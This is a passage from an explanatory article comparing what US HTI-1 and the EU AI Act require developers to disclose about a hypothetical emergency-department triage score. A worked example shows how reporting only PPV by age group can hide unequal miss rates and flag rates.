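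A delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private clinic that buys a triage score in early 2027 could use it for years without receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

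### A triage score under both laws

Suppose a company sells hospitals a score from 0 to 100 that predicts which patients arriving at an emergency department need urgent treatment. The score is part of the company's certified record software in the United States, and the company sells the same product in the EU. The table compares what each law would entitle a reader to learn if both were fully in force.

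| | US hospital, HTI-1 | EU hospital, Article 13 | EU authority, Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not required | Not named, but may be necessary to interpret the score | Main classification choices and the reasons for them |
| Features | Whether the model uses any of nine kinds of data | Input specifications, when appropriate | General logic, data and the relevance of different parameters |
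| Target | What the output value is | Intended purpose | What the model optimises for, and how people labelled the data |
| Tested populations | Demographics of the training data, and of outside test data if available | Relevant facts about the test data, when appropriate | Main characteristics of the test data, with signed reports |
| Fairness results | Results from the developer's test data, and from outside data if available | Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Accuracy by group, and measures of possible discrimination |

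The EU authority gets the most information in every row of the table. The American hospital would have had a firmer right to fairness results than the European one, but the European hospital should learn more about risks, oversight and how to interpret the score.

Even so, neither hospital could be sure of getting the figures it needed most, because neither law specifies which measures the developer must report. For example, the company might test the score on 1,000 patients, using a threshold of 60.

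| | Aged 75 and over | Under 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Urgent cases | 40 | 60 |
| Urgent cases flagged | 36 (90%) | 49 (82%) |
| Other patients flagged | 80 of 160 (50%) | 100 of 740 (14%) |
| PPV | 31% | 33% |

The company could report fairness by giving only the PPV for each age group, and the figures of 31% and 33% would look reassuringly similar. The hospital would not learn that the score misses 18% of urgent cases among younger patients and 10% among older ones, or that it flags half of the older patients who could safely wait. Annex IV would require the company to justify its choice of measure to an authority, not to the hospital, and the authority might not ask to see the file until something had gone wrong.

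A hospital can fix this by asking for the full table at the threshold it plans to use. The company can produce the table from the same test results, so cost would be a weak reason to refuse.

The US and the EU differ more in what they offer patients than in what they offer hospitals. HTI-1 gave American patients nothing, so the repeal takes nothing from them directly. A European patient would learn that a score had helped decide how long she waited, could ask for an explanation if the delay harmed her, and could look up the instructions in the public database. An American hospital considering the same product could also look up the instructions there, and may find that the company has to tell Europeans more than it has to tell its American customers.
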